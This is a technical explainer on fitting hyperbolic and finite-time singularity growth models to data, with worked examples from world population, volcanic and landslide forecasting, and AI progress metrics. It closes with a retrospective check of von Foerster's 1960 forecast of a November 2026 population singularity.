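# Fitting hyperbolic growth and finite-time singularity models to accelerating data

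## How hyperbolic growth differs from exponential growth

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity's proportional growth rate rises as a positive power of its size. The curve has a finite-time singularity, meaning it reaches infinity at a definite date. Exponential growth has a constant proportional rate, so every doubling takes the same time and the curve stays finite at every date. "Superexponential" is the broader term for any growth whose proportional rate rises over time, whether or not it reaches infinity.

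Researchers have fitted hyperbolic curves to world population, share prices and gross world product (GWP), the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. World population illustrates why a hyperbolic curve can suit such data better than an exponential one. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, the physicists Johansen and Sornette (2001) date the first billion people to 1804 and the second to 1927, a doubling that took 123 years. The next doubling, to 4 billion in 1974, took 47 years. An exponential curve cannot fit this series because its doubling time is constant.

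### The growth equation and its solution

Let y be the level of some quantity and dy/dt the speed at which it changes. Exponential growth obeys

dy/dt = s·y

where s is a constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the proportional growth rate, which is s at every level. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, writes the hyperbolic case with one more parameter:

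dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The proportional growth rate, g, is now s·y^B. The exponent B, called the scale effect, measures how strongly the growth rate responds to the level of y. When y doubles, g is multiplied by 2^B, so it doubles if B is 1 and rises by about 41% if B is 0.5. If B is 0, g is constant and growth is exponential.

To solve the equation for a positive B, put everything that involves y on one side, y^(−1−B) dy = s dt, and integrate from the starting level y₀ at time zero. The result is

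y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

The right-hand side falls in a straight line as time passes, so it must hit zero, and it does so at

t_c = y₀^(−B) / (s·B)

The left-hand side is 1 divided by y^B, which can only be zero if y is infinite. The date t_c is therefore the singularity, or critical time. Rewriting the solution in terms of the time that remains gives

y = [s·B·(t_c − t)]^(−1/B)

so the level is proportional to (t_c − t)^(−1/B). When B is 1 the level is simply a constant divided by the time left. That curve is a hyperbola, and the whole family takes its name from it.

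*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020), a more popular account of the same work, plots GWP on several sets of axes. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step is a tenfold increase, exponential growth is a straight line and hyperbolic growth still bends upwards. The hyperbola becomes straight only when the horizontal axis is also logarithmic and shows the years left until the critical time t_c, so that 1,000, 100 and 10 years before t_c are equally spaced. Plotted against the logarithm of the time left, the line has a slope of −1/B.

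### Time left and shrinking doublings

Two rules follow, and they make it possible to read a hyperbola without solving anything. Putting the solution back into g = s·y^B gives g = 1/(B·(t_c − t)), which rearranges to

time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

Neither s nor the level appears in it. Someone who knows the current growth rate and the scale effect knows the date.

Each doubling of the level multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, and so multiplies the time left before the singularity by 2^(−B). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(−B) times as long as the one before.

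A quantity growing exponentially at 2% a year, compounded continuously, keeps doubling about every 35 years. If the growth is instead hyperbolic with B = 1, the time left until the singularity is 1/(1 × 0.02), or 50 years. The first doubling takes half of that time, 25 years, the next takes 12.5 years, then 6.25, and the infinite series of doublings adds up to 50 years. With B = 0.5, the singularity is 100 years away, and the doublings take about 29 years, then 21, then 15.

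Johansen and Sornette stress that any positive B, however small, produces a singularity, although a small B may put it very far off. If growth is currently 2% a year, a B of 0.01 puts the singularity 5,000 years away. A singularity in a fitted curve is therefore a weak finding by itself. It matters more whether B is distinguishable from zero and how precisely it is estimated, since halving B doubles the time left.

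### Double-exponential and logistic growth

A growth rate can keep rising without the level becoming infinite in finite time. In double-exponential growth, for example, the logarithm of the level grows exponentially. The equation is dy/dt = k·y·ln y, so the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the level instead of a power of it. Each doubling then adds a fixed amount to the growth rate, whereas in hyperbolic growth each doubling multiplies it by a fixed factor. Doubling times still shrink, but roughly in the pattern 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the sum of that series grows without limit, so the level stays finite at every finite time.

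*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper on feedback in AI research, sets out the general test. If the speed of growth at level y is f(y), a small gain dy takes dy/f(y) units of time. Adding up those times over every level from the start to infinity gives the total climbing time:

t_c = ∫ dy / f(y), from y₀ to ∞

The model has a singularity if the total is finite. For f(y) = s·y^(1+B), the total is finite whenever B is positive, but for f(y) = k·y·ln y it is infinite. The same paper gives the example of a quantity that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. This growth is superexponential, but if the growth rate keeps rising in equal steps, the level follows roughly e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date.

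Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve with the equation dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K), where K is a ceiling, such as the largest population a territory can feed. While y is far below K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is nearly exponential. As y rises, the relative growth rate falls and the curve flattens out towards K.

The four patterns are almost identical at first but differ enormously later. In the table below, all four curves start at a level of 1 and initially grow at 2% a year. The logistic curve has a ceiling of 100, and the hyperbola has B = 1. The double exponential's growth rate itself grows by 2% a year, which matches the hyperbola's initial acceleration.

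| Years from start | Logistic | Exponential | Double-exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 20 | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| 40 | 2.22 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.65 | 2.66 | 5.28 | 50.0 |
| 60 | 3.28 | 3.32 | 10.2 | none (singularity at 50) |
| 100 | 7.08 | 7.39 | 595 | none |

After ten years, the highest and lowest curves are less than 2.5% apart. After twenty, when 40% of the time to the singularity has passed, the hyperbola and double exponential are noticeably above the exponential and logistic. But the hyperbola is still only 2% above the double exponential, a gap that modest measurement error would hide. The exponential and logistic are even harder to tell apart. They differ by about 1% at year 60, even though only the logistic has a ceiling, at 100.

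Growth that looks hyperbolic can also be the early part of a curve that levels off. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues, by analogy with the S-curve, that a damping term that is negligible at first can come to dominate at high levels and turn superexponential growth into a plateau. Data from the steep part of the curve would not reveal the damping.

### Why feedback can produce a hyperbola

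Exponential growth requires no contact between the members of a population. If two separate groups each grow at 2% a year, so does their total, and merging them doesn't change the rate. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues started from this observation in 1960, when they fitted a hyperbola to world population and got a singularity date in November 2026. According to Roodman, they reasoned that people do interact, and may compete for limited resources, which slows growth, or copy one another's innovations, which speeds it up. In either case, the growth rate depends on the size of the whole population. With B = 1, two equal groups that merge into a single population grow twice as fast as they did apart.

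Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned the idea into a short derivation. He assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something, whatever the size of the population. An invention costs the same however many people use it, so more people means faster technical progress for everyone, and the growth rate of technology is proportional to population. He also adopts Thomas Malthus's assumption that population rises until income per person is back at subsistence level. Better technology then supports more people instead of making each person richer, so the growth rate of population is proportional to the growth rate of technology. The growth rate of population is therefore proportional to population itself, which is the hyperbolic equation with B = 1.

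A weaker feedback loop can also produce hyperbolic growth. Kremer considers a version in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, so the same number of inventors raises technology by a smaller and smaller percentage as it advances. If land earns about a third of output, the growth rate of population is proportional to population to the power of two-thirds. Starting from 2% growth, the singularity would be 75 years away instead of 50.

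Roodman gives a numerical example of an economy whose four inputs are labour, capital, skills and technology. It starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, reinvestment doubles all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises ninefold to 36. If technology stayed at one unit, output would go 1, 2, 4, 8, which is ordinary exponential growth. The acceleration comes from technology, which, unlike the other inputs, everybody can use at once.

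Feedback alone does not guarantee a singularity. In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee built a model in which population and technology stimulate each other much as they do in Kremer's. Lee made the growth rates depend on the logarithms of the two quantities, and as Roodman points out, the solutions are double exponentials that never reach infinity. Kremer adapted Lee's model by replacing the logarithms with powers, which produced a singularity again. The two models describe nearly the same growth mechanism, but whether there is a critical time depends on the form of the growth-rate equations, which the mechanism does not determine.

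### What a singularity means in a model

No population or economy can become infinite. The economist Robert Solow, whom Roodman quotes, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to pass any bound eventually and another for it to do so "before Christmas". Johansen and Sornette write that "singularities are always mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena", and they take a singularity to foreshadow a change of regime, comparable to a phase transition such as the freezing of water. Friction and the finite size of any real system smooth out the singularity. One of their examples is a coin spinning to rest on a table. In the idealised mathematics it makes infinitely many rotations in a finite time, but in practice it turns faster and faster until air drag and contact with the surface stop it.

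The model must fail before t_c, because otherwise the quantity would become infinite. The abrupt change of regime is an additional claim that does not follow from the equation, since the growth rate may simply stop rising. Johansen and Sornette allow for a slowdown well before the critical time and interpret it as the rounding-off they expect. This is reasonable for a physical system, but it also makes the predicted date difficult to refute.

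Delay is one reason a growth rate might stop rising. The differential equation assumes that innovation is continuous and that every gain instantly speeds up the next one. Roodman notes that real innovations take time to spread, and that a process made of separate steps reaches very large numbers but not infinity. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if every trip round the feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, there is no singularity, however much each trip adds. Suppose, in the B = 1 case above, that each doubling is one trip and that no trip can take less than a year. The first five doublings, which shorten from 25 years to about a year and a half, are unaffected and take a little over 48 years in total. From then on the quantity doubles once a year, so its growth changes from hyperbolic to exponential less than two years before the critical time.

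Resources may run out as well. When Roodman added a stock of natural resources that economic activity depletes, his simulated economy took off and then collapsed.

Some singularities are harmless. The level can stay finite while its rate of change becomes infinite, as in the curve A − C·√(t_c − t), which reaches the value A with a vertical slope. Johansen and Sornette include such curves among finite-time singularities. Sometimes the infinity results from the choice of measure. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable, its average time between failures goes to infinity, but the percentage of tasks it does correctly rises only to 100.

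## Fitting a hyperbola and estimating its critical time

A hyperbola has three unknowns: the scale effect B, the critical time t_c and a constant that sets the level. Taking logarithms of the solution gives

ln y = a − (1/B)·ln(t_c − t)

where a is the constant. For any given t_c this is a straight line in ln(t_c − t), so ordinary linear regression finds a and B. Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his colleagues worked this way in 1960, settling on a date informally and then fitting the rest by least squares.

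Searching for all three unknowns at once is less reliable. Johansen and Sornette describe such a search on population and economic series as "highly degenerate", because many different curves had errors within a few per cent of one another. It is safer to put the date in by hand, fit the rest, and repeat for other dates:

1. Choose the quantity and the scale on which to measure it.
2. Decide whether its errors are absolute (so many units) or proportional (so many per cent).
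3. Pick a candidate t_c later than the last observation, and fit a and B by linear regression in logarithms.
4. Record the sum of squared errors, and repeat over a grid of dates.
5. Plot the best achievable fit at each date. This plot is the profile over the critical time.
6. Take as the interval for t_c all the dates that fit nearly as well as the best one.
7. Fit rival curves, such as an exponential, on the same error scale and compare them.

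### The quantity and its scale

If y becomes infinite at t_c, so does any positive power of y. Squaring y, for example, halves B but does not change t_c. The logarithm of y also becomes infinite at t_c, but it grows much more slowly and follows a different curve, so a hyperbola fitted to ln y is a different model from one fitted to y. Johansen and Sornette fitted hyperbolas to the logarithms of GWP and share indices, partly to reduce the effect of inflation. On the original scale, their curve is the exponential of a hyperbola, so its exponent is not comparable with a B estimated from GWP itself.

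A score with a maximum of 100% cannot grow to infinity, so it cannot have a singularity. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a tongue-in-cheek blog post from 2026, fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress, including MMLU, an exam for language models on which the later models in the data score about 90%. Progress on MMLU has to slow down near 100%, so a hyperbola is the wrong shape for it, as the post acknowledges. Converting the score p into odds, p/(1 − p), removes the maximum, but the odds become infinite when p reaches 100%, so any singularity in them comes only from the choice of measure.

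### Absolute or proportional errors

Least squares gives the same weight to an error of one unit wherever it occurs. Suppose a series runs 1, 2, 4, 8 and any value may be off by 10%. On the original scale, that is an error of 0.1 in the first value and 0.8 in the last, so after squaring, the last value counts 64 times as much as the first. If the analyst fits the logarithms instead, all four values count equally. If the analyst regresses the reciprocals 1/y on time, the first value counts 64 times as much as the last.

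Geologists often use the reciprocal scale. A precursor such as the rate of small earthquakes often accelerates before an eruption or landslide, and the Failure Forecast Method forecasts the event for the date when the fitted rate becomes infinite. Bevilacqua, Pitman and colleagues (2018) explain in *Probabilistic enhancement of the Failure Forecast Method using a stochastic differential equation* that most users assume what amounts to B = 1. The reciprocal of the rate then falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the failure time.

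*Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena* tests this shortcut on simulated and real data. The shortcut's assumptions did not match the actual error distribution, and the dates it produced were biased and imprecise. A generalised linear model, a regression that lets the analyst specify the error distribution, came closer to the true failure time.

Counts need their own treatment because their error is neither a fixed amount nor a fixed percentage. If events occur independently, a count of 100 is typically off by about 10, and a count of 10,000 by about 100. Some volcanic earthquakes are more evenly spaced than independent events would be. *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (Ignatieva, Bell and Worton, 2018) examines just over 1,000 earthquakes before an explosion at Tungurahua in Ecuador in July 2013. A model that allowed for their regular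 spacing fitted significantly better than one that assumed independence.

Curves can be compared by their fitting errors only if those errors are measured on the same scale. A sum of squared errors in the original units and one in logarithms have different units, so the smaller sum doesn't indicate a better fit. An online claim that a hyperbola fits AI time horizons better than an exponential was invalid because it relied on such a comparison. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

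### An example by hand

A series with the values 1, 2, 4 and 8 at years 0, 50, 75 and 87.5 has the reciprocals 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The reciprocals fall by 0.01 a year and reach zero at year 100, which is the critical time if B = 1.

If only the first two points are available and the second value is 10% too high, at 2.2 instead of 2, the reciprocal at year 50 is 0.4545. The line then falls by 0.0109 a year and reaches zero at about year 92. If instead the last value is 10% too high, at 8.8, a line through the reciprocals of the last two points reaches zero at about year 98.

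In both cases the analyst underestimates the time left by a sixth. At year 50 the estimate is 41.7 years instead of 50, and at year 87.5 it is 10.4 years instead of 12.5. The later forecast's error is about six years smaller only because less time remains.

*Towards Landslide Predictions* found a similar improvement with real data. A straight line fitted to the reciprocal of a slope's speed predicted dates that were much too late when the landslide was still far off, but its predictions were very good shortly before the slide. In one case, from about nine days before the slide, they were slightly better than those of a detailed friction model. The paper warns that fitting a straight line implicitly assumes both a power law and a particular value for its exponent.

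A wrong exponent can cause a large error in the predicted time left. The time left is 1/(B × growth rate), so a forecaster who assumes B = 1 will predict 70% of the true value if B is actually 0.7, and 130% if it is 1.3. Bevilacqua and colleagues give a range of exponents for most volcanic observations that corresponds to B between 0.7 and 1.3. The exponent is also hard to measure in advance. One standard technique estimates the acceleration from noisy differences between observations, and another works only once the eruption date is known.

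### The profile over the critical time

With B free, the example needs all four points. The table below shows the results of fitting a line in logarithms to the flawed series 1, 2.2, 4, 8 at each candidate date. The last column gives the likelihood of each date relative to the best one.

| Candidate t_c (year) | Fitted B | Sum of squared errors | Relative likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 1.79 | 0.108 | 0.002 |
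| 95 | 1.24 | 0.022 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.0064 | 0.57 |
| 103 | 0.92 | 0.0048 | 1 |
| 110 | 0.78 | 0.0087 | 0.31 |
| 120 | 0.64 | 0.019 | 0.06 |
| 150 | 0.44 | 0.048 | 0.01 |
| none (exponential) | 0 | 0.146 | 0.001 |

The best-fitting date is now year 103, which is too late. The same 10% error made the date too early when the fit used only two points and fixed B at 1. A high second value makes the series look less curved, and a smaller B with a later date matches that flatter shape.

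B and t_c trade off against each other throughout the table. The data determine the growth rate in the middle of the series fairly well, at a little over 3% a year around year 70. That rate determines the product of B and the time from year 70 to t_c, but not either factor separately. The product stays between 30 and 33 for every t_c from 95 to 120.

Johansen and Sornette had the same difficulty fitting world population. They tried critical times of 2030, 2040 and 2050, and all three captured the recent acceleration. Later dates fit the recent data better but the older data worse. When they let the date vary freely, the simple power law gave 2078, with B of about 0.5.

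The profile in the table drops quickly towards earlier dates, because the singularity cannot come before the last observation, and slowly towards later ones. When t_c is far beyond the data, ln(t_c − t) is almost linear in t, so the fitted hyperbola approaches an exponential. On an untransformed scale, a hyperbola with an added constant approaches a straight line. A series with no real sign of a singularity will therefore fit best at the last date in the grid, and extending the grid will move the "best" date later.

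This happened in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* when its author looked for a single date that suited all five measures. The author then searched each measure separately for a date at which the fit peaked and then got worse. Only the count of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI had such a peak, so the announced date rests on that series alone. Another of the five had two data points, which a hyperbola with a free scale and offset fits perfectly at any date.

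A peak inside the grid is necessary, but it is weak evidence of a singularity when the hyperbola includes an added constant, as it does in that post. For example, the values 1, 2 and 4 at years 0, 10 and 20 grow exponentially, but the curve 120/(40 − t) − 2 also passes exactly through all three and has a singularity at year 40. A peak at year 40 would show only that the series curves upwards, as every exponential does.

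### An interval for the date

Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, show how to turn a profile into an interval. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the likelihood of a candidate date relative to the best one is

R(t_c) = (SSE_min / SSE(t_c))^(n/2)

where SSE is the sum of squared errors and n is the number of observations. They keep every date for which R is above 0.05. In the worked example that gives an interval from about year 95 to year 122, or 8 years before the best date and 19 after it. For a regular likelihood with a single peak, a cut-off of 0.05 corresponds to a confidence level of about 98.6%, and a 95% interval needs a cut-off of about 0.15.

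A profile can also have more than one peak. Filimonov and colleagues fitted a seven-parameter price model to the Shanghai stock index over the 180 days up to its peak on 12 June 2015. The best-fitting critical time was in early July, with a squared error of 0.0597, but 18 June fit almost as well, with an error of 0.0604. After they corrected the profile for uncertainty in the other parameters, 18 June became slightly more likely than the July date. Reporting only the best date would have left out a quite different forecast that was almost as well supported.

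The correction matters because an ordinary profile treats the other parameters as known exactly at each date, which can make the interval too narrow, especially when there are few data. In the worked example, fitting three parameters to four observations leaves one degree of freedom. An F-test accounts for this when it compares the exponential's extra squared error with the hyperbola's remaining error. The ratio is about 29, but it would have to exceed 161 to reject the exponential at the 5% level. The interval of 95 to 122 is therefore far too narrow, and the four points do not rule out exponential growth, which has no singularity.

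The width of the interval depends heavily on the number of observations. With 10 observations, a date stays in the interval until its squared error is 82% above the minimum. With 100, the limit is 6%. An analyst who interpolates between ten real measurements to get 100 points will therefore report a much narrower interval without having any new information. Historical series often have this problem before the analyst does any interpolation. Johansen and Sornette note that population figures for past centuries all come from some kind of statistical regression, so a smooth curve fitted to them may partly recover the curve a demographer used to produce them.

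Serial correlation, in which neighbouring errors resemble each other, causes similar problems. A plague that kills a tenth of a population leaves it below trend for generations, and every census in that time reflects the same shock. If each error has a correlation of 0.8 with the one before, 90 observations estimate an average about as precisely as 10 independent ones. Roodman has a further objection to least squares. A shock also changes the growth that follows it, and a model that adds errors to a fixed curve cannot represent that effect on later values. He therefore builds the shocks into the growth equation, which gives a diffusion model, meaning one that predicts a range of probable levels for each future date instead of a single curve. As far as he could tell, most earlier fits to long-run population and GWP did not produce standard errors.

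Running totals make serial correlation almost certain, since each value contains all the earlier ones. Bell, Greenhough and colleagues (2011), in *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes*, found that earlier researchers had chosen between curves by fitting cumulative earthquake counts, and they regard any regression on such counts as invalid. They recommend fitting the rate and checking the residuals, the gaps between the data and the curve. Before the 1984 eruption of Mauna Loa in Hawaii, the daily rates stayed within the expected margin of a power law, but they lay below the curve and then above it instead of scattering around it at random.

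Refitting after leaving out some data helps check whether an estimate is stable, but it does not replace an interval. Johansen and Sornette estimated a critical time of 2052 ± 10 for world population by fitting an oscillating curve, more elaborate than a hyperbola, to eight versions of the same series. Seven versions gave similar results, but they shared most of their data. The eighth gave a significantly different result. Its data ended in 1970, so it was the closest of the eight to a real forecast made decades earlier.

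### Comparison with rival curves

A curve with more parameters will usually have smaller errors even if the extra parameters are useless. For this reason, as Seher and Main (2004), in *A statistical evaluation of a ‘stress-forecast’ earthquake*, point out, the sum of squared errors cannot by itself decide between models of different complexity. The usual remedy is an information criterion, which adds a penalty for each parameter. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

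AIC = −2 ln L + 2P

BIC = −2 ln L + P ln n

L is the highest likelihood the model achieves, P is its number of free parameters and n is the number of observations. Lower AIC and BIC values are better. With normal errors, −2 ln L equals n·ln(SSE/n) plus a constant that is the same for every model, where SSE is the sum of squared errors. A hyperbola has one more parameter than an exponential. With 10 observations, its SSE must be 18% lower than the exponential's to match it on AIC and 21% lower to match it on BIC. With 100 observations, the required reductions are 2% and 4.5%.

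As described above, interpolated or correlated data inflate n and make small improvements in fit look decisive, and this affects both criteria. The likelihoods must also be for the same data on the same scale. If one model has normal errors in y and the other has normal errors in ln y, the analyst has to add twice the sum of ln y to the second model's −2 ln L before comparing the models.

Bell and colleagues measured how often BIC identifies the right curve. They simulated 500 earthquake sequences with exponential acceleration and 500 with a power law, and fitted both curves to each. The correct curve had the lower BIC in 70% of cases with 20 earthquakes per sequence, 90% with 100, and 99% with 1,000. These conditions were favourable because each sequence ended at its singularity and the researchers supplied the singularity's date, which a forecaster has to estimate.

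They then cut the last 20 days from a simulated power-law sequence and treated the new end as the singularity. BIC now slightly favoured the exponential, by a likelihood ratio of 1.6, although a power law had generated the data. The two curves differ mostly in the final stretch, which a forecaster does not yet have. It may also be the worst measured. At Tungurahua, Ignatieva and colleagues had to omit the last 200 minutes because the earthquakes came so fast that they merged and some went uncounted.

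An expanding-window test measures directly how well a curve predicts. The analyst fits each curve to the early part of the series, scores its predictions against later observations, adds the next observation to the fitting data and repeats. A parameter that only helps a curve follow past noise tends to make these predictions worse, so no separate penalty for extra parameters is necessary.

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, applies this test to eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola. Each curve starts with at least four or five data points. The researchers calculated the typical prediction error for the next observation and for all observations within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months. They chose the six-month error as the main measure in advance, so that they could not later pick the period that favoured a particular curve.

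Epoch AI also interpolated some series to daily values, so that a burst of model releases would not count more than a quiet period. This is legitimate as long as nobody treats the daily values as independent evidence. To test the ranking of curves on these series, Epoch AI removed whole blocks containing 10% of the data instead of single days, because a single day's value is almost the same as its neighbours'. A curve counted as one of the best-performing if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials. Epoch AI describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal statistical test.

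The model that fits a record best may not forecast best. At Tungurahua, an inverse Gaussian distribution fitted the intervals between earthquakes slightly better than a gamma distribution did, but the gamma model gave better forecasts of the explosion. Ignatieva and colleagues traced the inverse Gaussian's better fit to earthquakes missing from the end of the record.

An expanding-window test also produces scores that are not independent, because the same late observations are used in many of them. Early on, a hyperbola is almost identical to an exponential, and if t_c is five years away, a six-month test covers only a tenth of that time. The test can show which curve better forecasts the next six months, but two curves with nearly equal scores may still have critical times decades apart, or one of them may have none.

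## The world population fit and its forecast for November 2026

In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to about 2,000 years of world population estimates and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. The three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois and published the paper in *Science*. The date has now passed, so the forecast can be checked against all 66 years it covered.

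### The equation and the 1960 fit

Population models usually assumed that crowding slows growth, which leads to the logistic curve. Von Foerster and colleagues accepted this for fruit flies in milk bottles and for other creatures that mostly compete. Humans, they argued, can communicate and form coalitions, until the whole population resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population may then protect its members better and improve their living conditions. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

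growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

The exponent 1/k is the scale effect B, and the solution is

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the critical time. Their estimates were:

- t₀ = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = (1.79 ± 0.14) × 10¹¹
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009, which makes B about 1.01

The data were 24 published estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1958, although according to a note, the calculations left out 1958. Von Foerster and colleagues discarded figures that seemed to be copied from one another. They said they had fitted all three parameters by least squares, but didn't describe how they searched for the best values. They reported a typical deviation of about 7% between the curve and the data.

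The fitted date of 2026.87 falls in mid-November, but its margin of five and a half years is too wide to identify a specific day. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs that the 13th was von Foerster's birthday and that the choice was a joke (Gibbs, 2026, *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*).

Von Foerster and colleagues took the 2026 date seriously. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They thought they were in a much better position because they had to extrapolate "only 4 percent" beyond their last observation.

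Calendar time is a misleading measure of that distance, because the extrapolation covered more growth than all of the data. On their curve, population multiplies about 28 times between the year 0 and 1958, and another 66 times between 1958 and one year before the singularity. The curve also fails when extended far enough backwards, since it implies that the first human lived 200 billion years ago. Von Foerster and colleagues acknowledged this and explained that the assumption of communication loses its meaning so far back.

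TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not believe the population would actually become infinite, and the paper's subtitle makes the forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia. He and his coauthors proposed a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", that would hold population constant by cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 value. They were confident, however, that technology would keep everyone fed for at least three more generations, so hunger would not stop the growth.

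### Replies in *Science*

In March 1961, the journal printed eleven pages of correspondence, which a library catalogue lists as *Doomsday*, by Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961). According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), mathematicians and demographers called the original paper "ridiculous" and "manifestly absurd", and its authors defended both the mathematics and the conclusions.

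The literal forecast was absurd. Each doubling on the curve takes about half the time remaining before t₀, so by the spring of 2025 the population would have had to double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy. But that objection applies only to the last few years before t₀ and gives no reason to expect the curve to fail in 1970 or 1990. For three decades, the population totals gave the critics little support. Umpleby, in *Papers on World Population*, lists two later contributions to *Science* whose titles reflect this: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" in 1975 and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" in 1987.

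### The forecast against the record

The table compares the formula with the actual population. The population figures up to 1999 are the milestones that Johansen and Sornette list, and the 2024 figure is the United Nations estimate quoted in IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction*. The formula values are for the middle of each year, and each growth rate is the average since the year in the previous row.

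| Year | Population (billions) | Formula (billions) | Actual growth (% a year) | Formula growth (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 2.8 | – | – |
| 1974 | 4.0 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 1987 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 1999 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 2024 | 8.2 | 76 | 1.2 | 9.7 |

The formula underestimated world population until the early 1990s, by 11% in 1974 and 6% in 1987, so people who checked it in those years could reasonably conclude that population was ahead of the forecast. SciTechDaily says the formula overtook the actual population in about 1993, and the milestones in the table also put the crossing at about that time. Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* still has population ahead of the formula in 1994. After the crossing, the error grew quickly. The formula gives 7 billion for the middle of 2000, nearly a billion too many, and almost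 29 billion for the middle of 2020, when the actual population was still below 8 billion.

The forecast fails even at the late end of its ±5.50-year margin. A singularity in 2032 would have required growth of more than 10% a year by 2024, but actual growth was about a tenth of that.

### Why the level lagged behind the growth rate

The growth rate had begun to fall long before 1993. Golosovsky (2010), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the Human Population of the Earth*, puts its peak at about 2.1% in 1962, IBTimes UK at 2.3% in 1963, and Johansen and Sornette at 2.1% in 1970. If either of the first two dates is right, the acceleration ended within three years of von Foerster's paper. According to Dnews' *Doomsday* (2026), Cohen commented that von Foerster described the pattern correctly just as it stopped holding, and that nobody at the time realised growth was peaking.

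A population's size reflects all its past growth, so a change in the growth rate takes years to show in it. Suppose that population follows a hyperbola with B = 1 until 60 years before the singularity, and that its growth rate then stays constant. After ten years, the hyperbola is only 1.6% above the actual population. After twenty, it is about 7% above, which is no more than the typical deviation in the 1960 fit. An analyst tracking only total population could therefore miss for two decades that the growth rate had stopped rising.

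The actual delay was longer because population first rose above the curve. In the 1960s it grew faster than the formula predicted, at 2.1% a year against 1.7%, and by 1974 it was 12% above the curve. The formula's growth rate then overtook the actual one, but at first by only half a percentage point a year, so the curve took nearly twenty years to catch up. In 1993 the predicted population was almost exactly right, but the predicted growth rate was about twice the actual one.

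Checking the growth rate would have shown much earlier that population was departing from the hyperbola. The time left before a hyperbola's singularity is 1/(B × growth rate), so with B at 1.01, growth of 2.1% a year in 1962 implied a singularity around 2009. Average growth between 1987 and 1999 implied one around 2058, and average growth between 1999 and 2024 implied one around 2090. The implied date moved later by more than one year per calendar year, whereas on a hyperbola with a fixed critical time it would stay constant.

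### Kremer's regressions and regional test

In 1993, Kremer regressed the population growth rate in each period on the population at its start, using a series that runs from one million BC to 1990. The annual growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people. The 1960 formula implies nearly the same slope. In Golosovsky's simplified version, with k equal to 1, the growth rate is N divided by 1.8 × 10¹¹, or 0.56 percentage points per billion. When Kremer also estimated the exponent B, he got 1.03 in one specification and 1.22 in another. If growth is currently 2% a year, the singularity would be 49 years away with the first value and 41 with the second.

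The advantage of this method over fitting a curve to the population level is that the regression contains no critical time, so B cannot trade off against t_c. A plague that lowers the population also lowers the growth the regression predicts next, so shocks carry forward, much as they do in Roodman's diffusion model. The method's weakness is that the growth rates for most of the million years come from uncertain reconstructions of population. The uncertainty is large even for the year 0, for which the 1960 formula gives about 95 million people, whereas Johansen and Sornette cite an estimate of about 300 million.

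Population and technology have both risen over the long run, so they might be correlated even without any feedback between them. Kremer looked for evidence that did not depend on this shared upward trend. When the ice age ended, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, which is a small island between Tasmania and mainland Australia. Until then, their inhabitants could share technology to some degree. If more people produce more inventions, the larger regions, which could support more people, should have advanced faster after the separation.

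By about 1500, before sustained European contact, the regions ranked in technology as Kremer's model predicts. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, which had farming and cities. Mainland Australians lived by hunting and gathering, Tasmanians had fewer kinds of tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out.

The common starting point makes this a better test of the feedback than a single world series. But it compares only five regions, which also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming. The ranking supports an effect of population on technology, but it cannot be used to measure B or to show that the effect is strong enough to produce a singularity.

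### Later fits and later dates

Johansen and Sornette revisited the forecast in 2001 with data up to 1998, three decades after the population growth rate peaked. They estimated critical times of 2052 ± 10 from the oscillating curve and 2078 from the simple power law. Both are later than von Foerster's, as expected when a hyperbola is fitted to data that include a slowdown.

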